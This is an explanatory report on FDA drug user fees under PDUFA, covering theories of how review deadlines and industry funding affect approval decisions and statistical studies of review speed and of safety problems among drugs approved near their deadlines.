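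The size of this effect is hard to predict. In Carpenter and Grimmer's simulations, raising a medium-sized bonus for meeting the deadline changed the rate of wrong approvals a great deal, but raising a small or very large one barely changed it. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that doubling the penalty for lateness could increase the error fourfold or more. These results are in the model's own units, and nobody has measured how much meeting a goal date is worth to the FDA, so nobody can say whether its bonus is small, medium or very large.

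Deadlines can also make review times less predictable. Suppose that, without a deadline, reviews of five drugs would take 11, 12, 13, 14 and 20 months, an average of 14. A 10-month deadline might shorten the first four reviews to 10 months and leave the last at 20. The average would fall to 12 months, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, would rise from 3.2 months to 4. A company would wait less on average but find it harder to predict its own drug's review time.

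Carpenter and Grimmer leave open whether deadlines do more harm than good, because patients gain when good drugs arrive sooner, and that gain may outweigh the extra mistakes. Their model also leaves out two possible benefits. It assumes that evidence builds up at the same pace however hard reviewers work, so a deadline cannot make them more efficient. It also leaves out the time a case spends in a queue, which a deadline might shorten. Carpenter and Grimmer knew of no model that combined queues with the decision to stop reviewing.

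### Can the agency simply refuse?

This theory differs most from the FDA's rules in how it treats refusals. In the model, the agency earns its bonus only by approving, but under PDUFA a refusal, called a complete response, also counts as meeting the goal date. If refusing had no downside for the agency, deadlines would produce hasty refusals, and the standard for approval would not change.

But a refusal costs time, because the drug then needs another round of review. In the example, waiting two months past the goal date cost 1. Suppose a complete response and a new round of review would cost 7. The agency's choices on the goal date are then:

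| Choice | Value of the decision | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve today | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Miss the date and decide two months later | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Send a complete response today | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The agency therefore approves the drug. If the burden of a new round were only 4, a complete response would be worth 10 in total and the agency would refuse approval. The effect of a deadline depends on how burdensome another round is to the agency. A deadline should produce weaker approvals where patients are desperate and companies are loud, and more complete responses and second rounds where there are few complaints. Studies that look only at approved drugs cannot detect the increase in complete responses and second rounds. The three-month extension for a major amendment weakens both effects, because it lets the agency wait without missing its goal.

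A deadline also affects only reviews that would otherwise run past it. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) compares it to a dean's rule that professors may spend no more than 30 minutes on a term paper. The rule changes nothing for professors who already take 15 minutes, but for those who used to take an hour, it may shorten the grading and may also make it worse. An agency with plenty of staff is like the first group, since its reviewers would usually finish on time anyway. The same 10-month goal could therefore be harmless in one year and damaging in another, depending on the agency's staffing. Results should be worst when a government imposes deadlines without paying for reviewers.

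The penalty for lateness also matters. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that missing a single deadline mainly brings criticism, while the 2012 article puts more emphasis on the threat to fee money. In either case the penalty is quick and visible, but the harm from a poor decision may take years to appear, and nobody may ever trace it to the rush.

### Money from the industry

The usual fear about user fees is regulatory capture. In the classic 1971 statement of the idea, *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, though readers have attached it to his name.

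By Stigler's figures, limits on oil imports cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, but he reasoned that each household lost too little to make learning about it worthwhile. The oil companies gained enough to organize, and they could offer a political party the votes and resources it needs. He argued that a legislator who refused favors to ten large industries would face determined opposition from all ten at the next election and get little thanks from everyone else.

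Stigler argued that what industries usually want most from government is control over who else may enter the market, because new rivals would soon share any cash subsidy. He noted that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. His statistical evidence was weaker. State weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s followed the interests of farmers and railroads much as he expected, but more than half of the estimates in his study of licensed occupations were too imprecise to support the theory. A ProMarket essay marking the article's fiftieth anniversary says that Stigler "overclaims", though it still recommends reading him. Sam Peltzman, whose study of the drug lag supplied the estimate about sleeping pills, offers a milder version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He argues that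 rules that do some good for safety can still protect large companies. His examples include the FDA's demand for proof, which big firms can afford more easily than small ones.

Carpenter cites work by Mary Olson, who found that among drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, reviews were shorter for companies with more employees, more research spending and more applications. On Stigler's reasoning, this would suggest that big companies had gained influence over the agency. But the pattern predates the effects of user fees, so fees cannot have caused it, and Carpenter's 2004 article offers an explanation that doesn't involve influence.

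Carpenter applies the stopping model to a case in which all companies have the same political influence and make equally good products. The agency has seen many drugs from an established company and few from a new one, so it starts each review of the established company's drugs with less uncertainty. It therefore gains less by waiting and approves them sooner. Up to a point, a familiar company can get faster approval than an unknown one even with a below-average reputation for safety.

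The first company to treat a disease also has an advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients press the agency hard when they have no treatment and stop once they have one. Suppose a disease has 100,000 sufferers and the first drug helps 60% of them. The agency's payoff from approving it depends on 60,000 people. A second drug that helps 80% is better, but it counts only for the 32,000 it would help among the 40,000 whom the first drug did not. The agency has about half as much reason to hurry, so the better drug waits longer. Large companies can more easily afford to enter new fields early, and can survive a delay that would ruin a start-up.

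The assumption about patients is strong, since people often want a better or cheaper drug than the one they take. Carpenter defends it with the example of AIDS activists, who crowded the FDA's headquarters while a drug was under review but took their protest about prices to the New York Stock Exchange. In the model, even an honest and careful agency produces favorable results for large companies, so such results are weak evidence of capture. The model does not rule out capture, however, and when Carpenter adds political clout for some companies, the advantage of being first grows.

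### A fee for one drug and a program that must be renewed

A company owes the application fee whatever the FDA decides, and an approval barely raises the agency's total income, so the fee gives the FDA no direct reason to favor the company that paid it. If the agency did favor applicants who paid, similar applicants with a waiver or exemption should fare worse.

The FDA needs a new agreement every five years to keep most of its review money, which gives it a reason to keep the industry as a whole satisfied. This kind of influence should show up in the program's rules on what the agency promises, which tasks have deadlines and how it may spend the fees. The program has many goals for meetings with companies and few for safety monitoring, which fits this prediction. It also fits the more innocent explanation that companies ask for goals about the services they pay for.

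Tax funding would remove this dependence, but drug companies could still influence the FDA through elected politicians, as Stigler described, by lobbying Congress, which would control the agency's funding. Companies also have some reason not to weaken the FDA too far. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, ask whether approval rules shape what consumers believe about the products they can buy. If they do, a company gains from an approval that doctors and patients trust, and would lose some of that gain if the agency approved everything.

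### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Pattern to expect | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Shorter waits across the whole review, with the largest gains where the backlog was worst | Little change in speed where staff grew most |
| Deadlines | Decisions pile up just before the goal date, with few just after it | Decisions spread smoothly across the goal date |
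| Familiarity with the company | Experienced companies get faster approvals, with or without fees | Large companies still do better than small ones with equal experience |
| Dependence on industry money | Standards loosen at every point in the review as the fee share grows | Tax-funded agencies loosen their standards just as much |

The 1997 agreement is a good test of the deadline explanation because it cut the standard goal from 12 months to 10. Extra reviewers could speed up every review, but they could not move a cluster of decisions from the twelfth month to the tenth. Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals clustered around the goal dates. Timing alone is not conclusive, though, because a Cato Institute research summary also describes surges of approvals at the end of months and years, which are unrelated to PDUFA. A deadline effect on safety should appear in drugs approved close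 to their own goal dates, whatever the time of year.

To test whether familiarity explains large companies' advantage, Carpenter proposes comparing large and small companies that have previously submitted the same number of drugs. If the advantage shrinks or disappears, the agency was probably responding to the companies' experience. His theory also predicts that the advantage of being first depends on how well patients have organized, whereas capture theory predicts that it depends on how well companies have organized.

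The five-year renewal cycle provides a separate test of whether dependence on renewal affects the FDA's decisions. The agency's need for industry support varies with the congressional calendar, but its staff numbers and goal dates do not. If the FDA became more lenient in the year or two before each renewal and stricter again afterwards, neither its workload nor its deadlines would explain the pattern.

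## Statistical studies of review speed

The FDA approved new drugs much faster in the decade after 1992. Researchers disagree about how much of the speedup came from the fees, and whether the money or the deadlines mattered more. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), which Senator Kennedy's committee requested while considering that year's renewal of the fees, gives the median time from submission to approval in months. That time includes the periods companies spent fixing problems between rounds of review.

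| Year of approval | Standard drugs | Priority drugs | Biologics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 27 | 21 | 15 |
| 1994 | 23 | 15 | 24 |
| 1995 | 18 | 5 | 32 |
| 1996 | 17 | 7 | 17 |
| 1997 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| 1998 | 13 | 6 | 18 |
| 1999 | 14 | 6 | 17 |
| 2000 | 13 | 6 | 24 |
| 2001 | 14 | 6 | 22 |

Priority drugs had made nearly all their gains in approval speed by 1995, and standard drugs by 1998. Approval times for novel standard drugs then rose from about 13 months in 1998 to about 20 in 2000 and 2001. Biologics, which are medicines made from living cells or organisms, came under the same fees and deadlines but show no lasting improvement. The FDA approved so few of them each year that their median approval time fluctuates. Officials also told GAO that some biotechnology companies had trouble showing that they could make their products consistently, a problem that faster review could not fix.

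The FDA approved 259 novel drugs from 1993 to 2000, up from 193 in the previous eight years, so it did not speed up reviews by handling fewer drugs.

### The backlog and the earlier decline

These medians group drugs by year of approval, and most drugs approved in 1993 were submitted before the fees began. GAO found in 1995 that the average fell from 33 months to 19 before the fees when drugs were grouped by year of submission, but rose from 29 months in 1987 to 33 in 1993 when they were grouped by year of approval.

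The averages by year of approval include the old applications that the FDA was clearing. In 1993, 24% of the drugs the FDA approved had waited more than four years. In 1994 the share was 10%, and the average dropped by more than seven months. A comparison from 1993 therefore starts when the averages were near their highest, and part of the fall from 27 months to 14 reflects the end of the backlog.

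Reviewers hired with fees can't have cleared much of the backlog. The FDA spent only $9 million of fee money in fiscal year 1993, compared with $127 million from taxes, and new reviewers needed training. Officials may still have worked through old cases because they knew the deadlines were coming.

The decline before 1992 was also uneven. For novel drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the average review time fell from 33 months for 1987 submissions to 23 for 1989 submissions, then stayed at 23 through 1991. The share of the later improvement credited to the fees would therefore range from almost none, if the 1987–1989 decline is projected forward, to nearly all, if the flat 1989–1991 average is used instead.

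### How much of the fall came from the fees

Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, tried to separate the effect of the fees from the existing trend. They studied 662 novel drugs and biologics submitted to the FDA between October 1979 and September 2002 and approved by May 2004. The FDA supplied the data, and one of the four researchers was on leave from a university to advise the FDA commissioner.

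Their equation estimates the yearly percentage change in approval time, and lets that rate differ under the first and second fee agreements. It holds constant each product's priority status, disease area and time in development, among other things. Approval times were falling by about 1.7% a year without the fees. They fell by a further 7.6% a year under the first agreement and 3.6% a year under the second. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if only the older trend had continued:

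| Year of submission | Estimated months to approval | Older trend only |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| 1997 | 14.9 | 22.3 |
| 2002 | 14.2 | 20.4 |

On these figures, PDUFA accounts for 80% of the fall by 1997 and about 62% of the fall by 2002. Nearly all the benefit came in the first five years. This pattern fits a queue, where extra reviewers help most when an agency is close to full capacity. Berndt and colleagues also suggest that the FDA made the easiest improvements first.

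The 62% estimate is very uncertain because the estimate of the older trend has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. The data are consistent with anything from almost no decline to a decline of about 3.3% a year. At 3.3%, approval times would have fallen to about 17.4 months by 2002 without the fees, and PDUFA would account for about a third of the fall. With almost no earlier trend, it would account for close to 100%. The researchers also adjusted for periods when the FDA had no confirmed commissioner. In three of the four versions, the older trend disappeared and PDUFA's effect grew, but they called these results fragile.

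The equation's estimated review time also jumps from about 15 months for 1997 submissions to 17.6 months for 1998 submissions. The equation multiplies each agreement's yearly reduction by all the years since 1992, so the estimate rises abruptly when the smaller reduction replaces the larger one. The jump is therefore not good evidence that reviews slowed.

Olson (2002), in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA*, asked whether the fees had any effect beyond paying for more staff. The study used average approval times for each year from 1971 to 1998 and controlled for the FDA's budget, staff and number of new applications. Approval times were still 34% to 35% shorter after the reform. Olson attributes this to the incentives created by the threat of non-renewal and the yearly reports to Congress.

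Like Berndt and colleagues, Olson credits PDUFA with cutting approval times by roughly a third from what they would otherwise have been. But Berndt and colleagues' estimate includes the effect of hiring, while Olson's leaves it out. If both were right, the additional reviewers would have contributed very little to the speedup.

Olson's main evidence against the importance of staff is that, before 1992, approval times were longer in years when the drug center had more people. The backlog could also explain this pattern, because if newly hired reviewers finished old cases, the average approval time for drugs approved that year would rise even though the agency was working faster. Olson's data also cover only about six years after the reform, and the estimated effect of the reform would include anything else that changed in those years.

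Carpenter et al. (2003) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Approval Times for New Drugs*. They compared approval times for 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 with the number of FDA staff and the characteristics of the companies. Each additional 100 staff was associated with a review 3.3 months shorter. The amount of money for staff appeared to matter much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers.

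A saving of 3.3 months per 100 additional staff is plausible if it refers to the FDA's drug center, which by Olson's count grew from 1,408 staff in 1992 to 1,780 in 2000. At that rate, the 372 extra staff would have saved about 12 months. In Berndt and colleagues' data, the average review time also fell by 12 months, from 28 for drugs submitted between 1987 and 1992 to 16 under the second agreement. But GAO counted everyone who worked on drug and biologic review and found more than 1,000 additional staff by 2000. The same rate would then save 35 months, which is longer than the whole review took, so the rate can't hold for every count of staff or at every staffing level.

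Carpenter and Olson continued the disagreement in 2004, when the *Journal of Health Politics, Policy and Law* published Olson's full article on user fees and Carpenter's *Staff Resources Speed FDA Drug Review* in the same issue. The disagreement is hard to settle with the available data, because no group of similar drugs got only the reviewers or only the deadlines. Most of the data also cover only approved drugs. Berndt and colleagues could not get information on rejected or withdrawn applications, because the FDA had promised companies confidentiality.

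One study does suggest that the deadlines had an effect. Olson (2000), in *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms*, examined drugs approved between 1990 and 1995. Before the reform, large and experienced companies got faster reviews, but this advantage disappeared in the first three years after it. Only foreign companies kept an advantage, and it was smaller than before. Differences between disease areas disappeared too. If agencies move faster with companies they know, as Carpenter's theory predicts, experienced companies should have kept their lead. A common deadline would shrink such differences because it puts the most pressure on the reviews that would otherwise take longest. However, three years of approvals is a small sample, so a modest advantage could have gone undetected.

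### Better applications, meetings and electronic filing

Companies may have started to submit better applications, and GAO's 1995 figures show signs of this before user fees began. Among applications the FDA eventually approved, the average number of review rounds fell from 2.4 for those submitted in 1987 to 1.9 for those submitted in 1992, and the average number of major amendments fell from 4.3 to 2.3. Approval times fell by 14 months. Having fewer rounds would account for about seven of those months if each round had stayed at its 1987 length, or about five if each had already shortened to its 1992 length. GAO could not tell whether the companies or the FDA had changed.

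Applications may have kept improving after 1992. By Olson's count, the FDA eventually approved about 66% of applications from the years before PDUFA and 80% of those submitted from 1993 to 1995. PDUFA may have caused part of this improvement, since a fee of $100,000 or more may have discouraged companies from submitting weak applications. A lower standard for approval would also raise the approval rate, however, and approval rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

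The FDA first formally committed to meeting with companies before submission in the second user-fee agreement. It began counting these meetings in fiscal year 1999, when it scheduled 1,468. A full meeting during clinical testing involved about 17 reviewers and took 125 to 545 hours of staff time. By then, review times for priority drugs had been about six months for several years, so the new commitments cannot explain the original fall in review times. Some companies had met with the FDA before 1992, and Berndt and colleagues wanted to account for this, but a measure of those meetings existed for only 166 drugs.

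None of these researchers measured electronic filing. A slow shift from paper to computers would be part of Berndt and colleagues' older trend, but any acceleration in that shift after 1992 would be counted as an effect of PDUFA. Olson notes that fee money helped pay for better information technology at the FDA, so computers could also have been one way the fees sped up review.

### Did the work move to before the clock?

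An agency can shorten its official review times by starting the clock later. The FDA measured from the submission of the application it accepted, while GAO measured from the first submission, even if the FDA had refused it. About 9% of the applications in GAO's 1995 study were resubmissions after a refusal, and those companies took an average of 1.7 months to resubmit. Averaged over all applications, the difference is about five days, which is far too little to matter.

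Companies might also be doing more of the work before they submit. To check, Berndt and colleagues ran the same analysis on the time between a company's request to begin human trials and its application for approval. That period had been growing by 2.6% a year, but it roughly stopped growing under the fee agreements. If reviewers had pushed their work back into development, the period should have grown faster.

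Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020), in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018*, found that review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017. But the total time from permission to begin human trials to approval did not change, according to Physician's Weekly (2020), so development before submission must have lengthened by about as much as review shortened.

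Larger or more complicated trials could explain this without any change at the FDA, and the trend Berndt and colleagues found began before the fees. But their data stop in 2002, and the FDA has since made many more commitments to advise companies. Some of the analysis that reviewers once did after submission may now happen in meetings with companies beforehand. Either way, faster review did not shorten patients' wait between a drug's first human trial and its approval.

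The mix of drugs changed as well. According to RAPS's *Do FDA's Reforms Need Reforming*, Darrow and colleagues found that 48% of drugs approved from 1986 to 1996 used at least one of the FDA's programs for speeding up development or review, compared with 64% of those approved from 2008 to 2018. In 2018 alone, the share was 81%. If priority reviews always took eight months and standard reviews 12, raising the priority share from 30% to 60% would cut the average from 10.8 months to 9.6 without making any review faster. Long-run comparisons that do not separate priority from standard reviews include some of this effect.

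### First decision and final approval

Berndt and colleagues show that approval can come long after a timely decision. Under the first agreement, the FDA aimed to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months. Of the standard drugs it eventually approved, only 14% were approved within 12 months, and it took 42 months for 90% to be approved. Under the second agreement, the figures were 20% and 36 months. For priority drugs, the share approved within six months was 22% under the first agreement and 23.5% under the second. GAO's median for priority drugs was about six months, which suggests that many approvals came just after the six-month mark, though the two samples differ.

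The FDA made many of its decisions quickly even before the fees. When GAO applied the PDUFA goals retroactively to applications from 1987 to 1993, it found that 67% of decisions would have been on time. FDA officials objected that an earlier letter might have listed the problems in only one section of an application, while a letter under PDUFA had to list them all. Their objection is fair, so the rise from 67% to 90% understates the improvement.

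The number of review rounds then became a problem. Among approved standard drugs and biologics, the share that had needed one round fell from 54% in fiscal year 1998 to 37% in 2001, while the share that had needed three rose from 12% to 27%. The FDA and the industry acknowledged that applications were going through more rounds so that the agency could meet its goals. Reviewers who found a problem late could send an "approvable" letter, which said the FDA would approve the drug if the company resolved certain issues. Sending the letter met the goal, and the company then began another round.

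The theory of deadlines predicts this when another round of review adds little to the agency's work. It also helps explain why standard novel drugs took longer to approve after 1998 even as the deadline for a decision got shorter. The FDA's on-time record did not reflect this slowdown.

### Where the staff came from

GAO also found that much of the growth in drug review came from resources taken from the FDA's other work. Between fiscal years 1992 and 2000, drug and biologic review gained the equivalent of 1,069 full-time staff while the rest of the agency lost 1,165, so the FDA's total barely changed. Officials spent more tax money on drug review than the law required, to be sure of meeting the minimum, because they could not know the exact amount until the end of the year. Congress also left the FDA to cover about $250 million in federal pay raises from 1994 to 2001, so the agency cut staff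 outside drug review and inspected medical device manufacturers less often.

Reviewers were also under strain. From 1998 to 2000, an average of 10.5% of the FDA's medical officers left each year, compared with 4.7% at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. Drug companies paid more and hired people with review experience. Reviewers of biologics spent about 12 days a year on training, although the FDA recommended 20. In a survey, 27% of drug and biotechnology companies said that reviewers' lack of expertise impeded approval, up from 17% in 1995. None of the statistical estimates of review speed accounts for these problems.

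### Recent performance

The gains in review speed have lasted. *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals, Regulatory Pathways, and Review Time* (2025), a conference study covering 1980 to 2024, found that the median review took 26.6 months before PDUFA and 10.0 months in the most recent period, which begins with the 2012 renewal. The range covering the middle half of reviews narrowed from 23.6 months to 4.1, so companies can predict the length of a typical review much better than they could before the fees. But this measure ignores the extremes, so it does not rule out Carpenter and Grimmer's concern that a few drugs that miss the deadline wait much longer than the rest.

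The FDA met eight of its 10 review goals for fiscal year 2023 submissions and met 10 for 2024 submissions, according to its fiscal year 2024 *Performance Report to Congress*. It met 17 of its 30 procedural goals, such as holding meetings on time, in 2023 and 25 of 32 in 2024.

Approvals in the first round have become much more common. For applications submitted from 1987 to 1992, the FDA's first decision was an approval only 13% to 21% of the time. Preliminary figures for recent years are:

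| Fiscal year of filing | Priority applications | Standard applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77% | 56% |
| 2024 | 76% | 68% |

The older figures count every submission, including those the FDA refused to file, but that explains only a small part of the difference. GAO's 37% for 2001 is a share of the drugs the FDA approved that year, while the recent figures are shares of all the applications it filed, so the improvement since 2001 is larger than a direct comparison shows.

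When more drugs win approval in the first round, the average total wait falls even if each decision takes as long as before. Suppose a first decision takes 12 months, and a drug that fails needs another 12 to be fixed and reviewed again. The average wait is 20 months if a third of the drugs that eventually win approval do so in the first round, and 16 months if two-thirds do.

Part of the increase came with the fifth agreement, in fiscal year 2013, which added meetings during the review and started the review clock 60 days later. First-round approval rates were significantly higher under that system, according to Citeline's *PDUFA V 'Program' First-Cycle Approval Rates Significantly Higher For All Applications*. Reviewers and companies had two more months to settle problems, so a slightly slower first decision may have led to faster approval.

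Approval times have risen slightly in recent years. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* reported a median of 11.7 months for novel products approved in 2024, along with a rise in missed goal dates. Silverman's *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* (2026) reported that median times still matched the goals in 2025, a year of heavy staff losses. However, a median can stay on target while a growing minority of decisions come late.

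## Statistical studies of drug safety after approvals near the deadline

If the FDA lowers its standard to meet a goal date, as the theory of deadlines predicts, the drugs it approves just before that date should cause more problems in patients. Researchers can't observe the standard, but they can observe some of the problems, because a company may withdraw a drug for safety reasons or the drug may get a boxed warning, the most serious warning a US drug label can carry. These events often come years after approval, when far more people have taken the drug than took it in trials.

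### The 2008 study and its correction

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008) tested whether drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. It used FDA approval dates back to 1950 to compare reviews with and without deadlines. After PDUFA began, a disproportionate share of approvals came in the two months before the deadline.

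Researchers compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines with other drugs approved under the deadlines. According to the Harvard News Office's *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals*, companies were two to three times as likely to withdraw the near-deadline drugs for safety reasons. These drugs were also two to seven times as likely to get a new boxed warning or to have a dosage form, such as a particular tablet, discontinued, though companies often discontinue a dosage form because few doctors prescribe it.

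Severe safety problems, meaning withdrawals or new boxed warnings, occurred in 14% of near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others, an odds ratio of about 5. An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group by the odds in another. For rare events, it is close to the number of times as likely the event is in the first group as in the second.

The FDA disputed the study within a day. Officials said they could not replicate the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of the FDA's drug center, called the gap between the two sets of data "considerable." He also said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the goal date. If so, the study's comparison group was unusual.

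The agency's economist Clark Nardinelli set out its objections in a letter to the journal, and Carpenter replied with corrected figures, a 151-page memo and the raw data. He admitted leaving out "four or five" boxed warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many as well. The corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, cover drugs approved from 1993 to 2005:

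| | Near-deadline drugs | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved | 88 | 226 |
| Share with a withdrawal or new boxed warning | 15% | 5% |
| Approximate number of drugs | 13 | 11 |

The odds ratio falls to about 3.4. A difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand, so the correction weakened the finding without removing it. But the whole effect comes from about nine drugs in 13 years. Of the 88 near-deadline drugs, 13 had problems, and about four would have at the other group's 5% rate. If three of the 13 problem drugs belonged in the other group, a difference of the remaining size would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. Small errors in approval dates or warnings could therefore change the conclusion, which is why the two sides argued over individual drugs.

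By then, FDA officials said they had recently authorized managers to miss a goal date if necessary. Carpenter suggested that safety might improve if the FDA relied less on deadlines and more on steady growth in its resources, but he did not ask for an end to deadlines.

### The 2012 follow-up

Four years later, Carpenter and colleagues examined a longer record of 1,034 novel drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting. They held constant the size of the FDA's drug center, the year of submission and the identity of the 50 largest companies. The table gives their relative approval rates for standard drugs, with higher numbers meaning more approvals:

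| Month after submission | 12-month goal (1993–1997) | 10-month goal (after 1997) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The peak in approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the goal did, which is strong evidence that the goal dates affected when the FDA approved drugs. Priority drugs followed the same pattern. Their rate was 17.5 in the sixth month, compared with 2.1 in the fourth and 1.5 in the eighth. The drop after the 10-month goal was not statistically significant, and each monthly figure is based on few approvals.

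The rates also have smaller peaks that the article does not discuss. They come in the thirteenth month under the 10-month goal, the fifteenth under the 12-month goal and the ninth for priority drugs, each three months after the original goal date. The FDA can extend a goal date by three months, so these peaks are probably approvals at extended deadlines.

The 2008 study counted a drug as near-deadline only if the FDA approved it in the last two months before its first goal date. A drug approved on an extended goal date, or on the goal date of a second round, went into the comparison group. This definition probably explains much of the gap between Throckmorton's "vast majority" and the 28% of drugs that the study classed as near-deadline. If reviewers also hurry to meet later goal dates, the comparison group includes rushed drugs and the study understates the effect of deadlines. But a drug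 that went through a second round also got more scrutiny, which may have made the comparison group safer.

For safety, the 2012 article used 337 drugs submitted from 1993 to 2006. The researchers controlled for the disease treated, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors:

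| Event after approval | Odds ratio for near-deadline drugs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Dosage form discontinued | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Near-deadline drugs also received about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. The effect on discontinued dosage forms, which had looked large in 2008, was no longer statistically significant. The other effects remained significant, but the estimate for withdrawals is so imprecise that the true increase could be modest or very large. The 337 drugs treated 137 diseases, so each drug had few close comparisons.

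The article suggests one way deadlines might harm safety. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before a committee of outside experts. Drugs approved close to the goal date seemed even less likely to, though that result was significant in only one of two models. Outside experts often discuss what a drug's label should warn about, so skipping them could leave risks off the label even if approving the drug was the right decision.

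Nardinelli answered this article too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious confounding variables, other factors that could explain the link. After fixing the errors and adding those variables, they found a relationship that was "neither robust nor statistically significant." That is plausible for an estimate based on so few events, but for the same reason it does not show that the effect is zero. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Nardinelli was defending his own agency and Carpenter had developed the theory that predicted the finding.

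### Later drugs and other researchers

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing and colleagues followed 222 novel drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, affecting 32% of the products. Half of the affected products had their first event more than 4.2 years after approval, according to Healio (2017).

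About 24% of the products, or 52, were approved near the deadline. They had 1.9 times as many safety events as the others (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). The ratio was similar for biologics, at 1.93, and slightly higher for products given accelerated approval, at 2.20. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor. Psychiatric drugs had the highest ratio, at 3.78.

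This is the best support for Carpenter's finding from outside his group, though some of the drugs are the same. Nearly all the events were warnings and communications, which vary in seriousness and whose number depends on how readily the FDA issues them. The 1.9-fold increase is also smaller than the odds ratios in the earlier studies. Estimates from small samples tend to shrink when other researchers repeat the work, so an effect closer to two than to seven is more believable.

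In this sample, drugs approved in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events of the rest (rate ratio 0.46, interval 0.24 to 0.87). The likely explanation is that the FDA quickly approved the drugs with the strongest evidence, not that short reviews made drugs safer. The drugs still under review as the deadline approached would then have been harder cases from the start.

### Are near-deadline drugs simply harder cases?

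Selection of this kind could produce Carpenter's result even if reviewers were equally careful every day. Suppose the FDA approves 150 straightforward drugs, each with a 4% chance of a later safety problem, and 150 difficult drugs, each with a 12% chance. Reviewers finish 120 straightforward and 30 difficult drugs early, and the other 30 straightforward and 120 difficult drugs near the deadline. The problem rate is then 5.6% in the early group and 10.4% in the near-deadline group, although the deadline changed no decision.

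Every study described so far tries to address this by adjusting for a drug's known characteristics. The 2012 article also matched near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, and discarded those without a good match. Adjustment and matching help only with differences that a researcher can measure, such as the disease or the novelty of the drug. They miss problems that a reviewer saw in the trial data, such as worrying liver tests in a few patients, and problems of that kind would prolong a review.

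Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved after the same length of review before deadlines existed, and the results agreed with their main finding. This partly addresses the concern that drugs with reviews of that length were simply harder to evaluate, since the older drugs should then have had just as many safety problems.

But a deadline also changes which drugs are approved near it. A difficult, riskier drug that would have taken 16 months to review before 1992 might be approved at 12 months under the deadline. The near-deadline group would then look worse than older drugs with the same review time, even if four more months of review would have revealed nothing. Comparing the two groups therefore rules out the simplest form of selection, but it cannot show that more review time would have prevented any harm.

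The FDA gained 60 more days to review novel drugs in fiscal year 2013. This change would be a useful test of whether hurry caused the safety problems. If it did, the problems should have become less common among drugs approved near the deadline once reviewers had more time. Carpenter's data end with drugs approved in 2007 and Downing's with drugs approved in 2010, so neither covers the change.

### Approvals before holidays and at month-ends

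How hard a drug is to review should have little to do with the time of year, so a year-end rush of approvals offers a cleaner test of whether deadlines affect safety. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, gathered 3,312 US approvals and 4,871 from other countries and the European Union, mostly from 1980 onward. They found that regulators approved 18.6% of all the drugs in December, about two and a half times the average for other months. The share was 15% in the United States and 21% elsewhere.

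American drug approvals were 45.5% more common in the last ten days of a month than in other ten-day periods. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. No official target explains these patterns. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September, and goal dates depend on when companies submit. Cohen and colleagues think that officials like to finish pending work before a break.

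Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more reported side effects, including hospitalizations and deaths, after the researchers adjusted for disease, year and other factors. The link was stronger in Decembers that followed a slow year, when regulators had more catching up to do, as one would expect if haste caused the harm.

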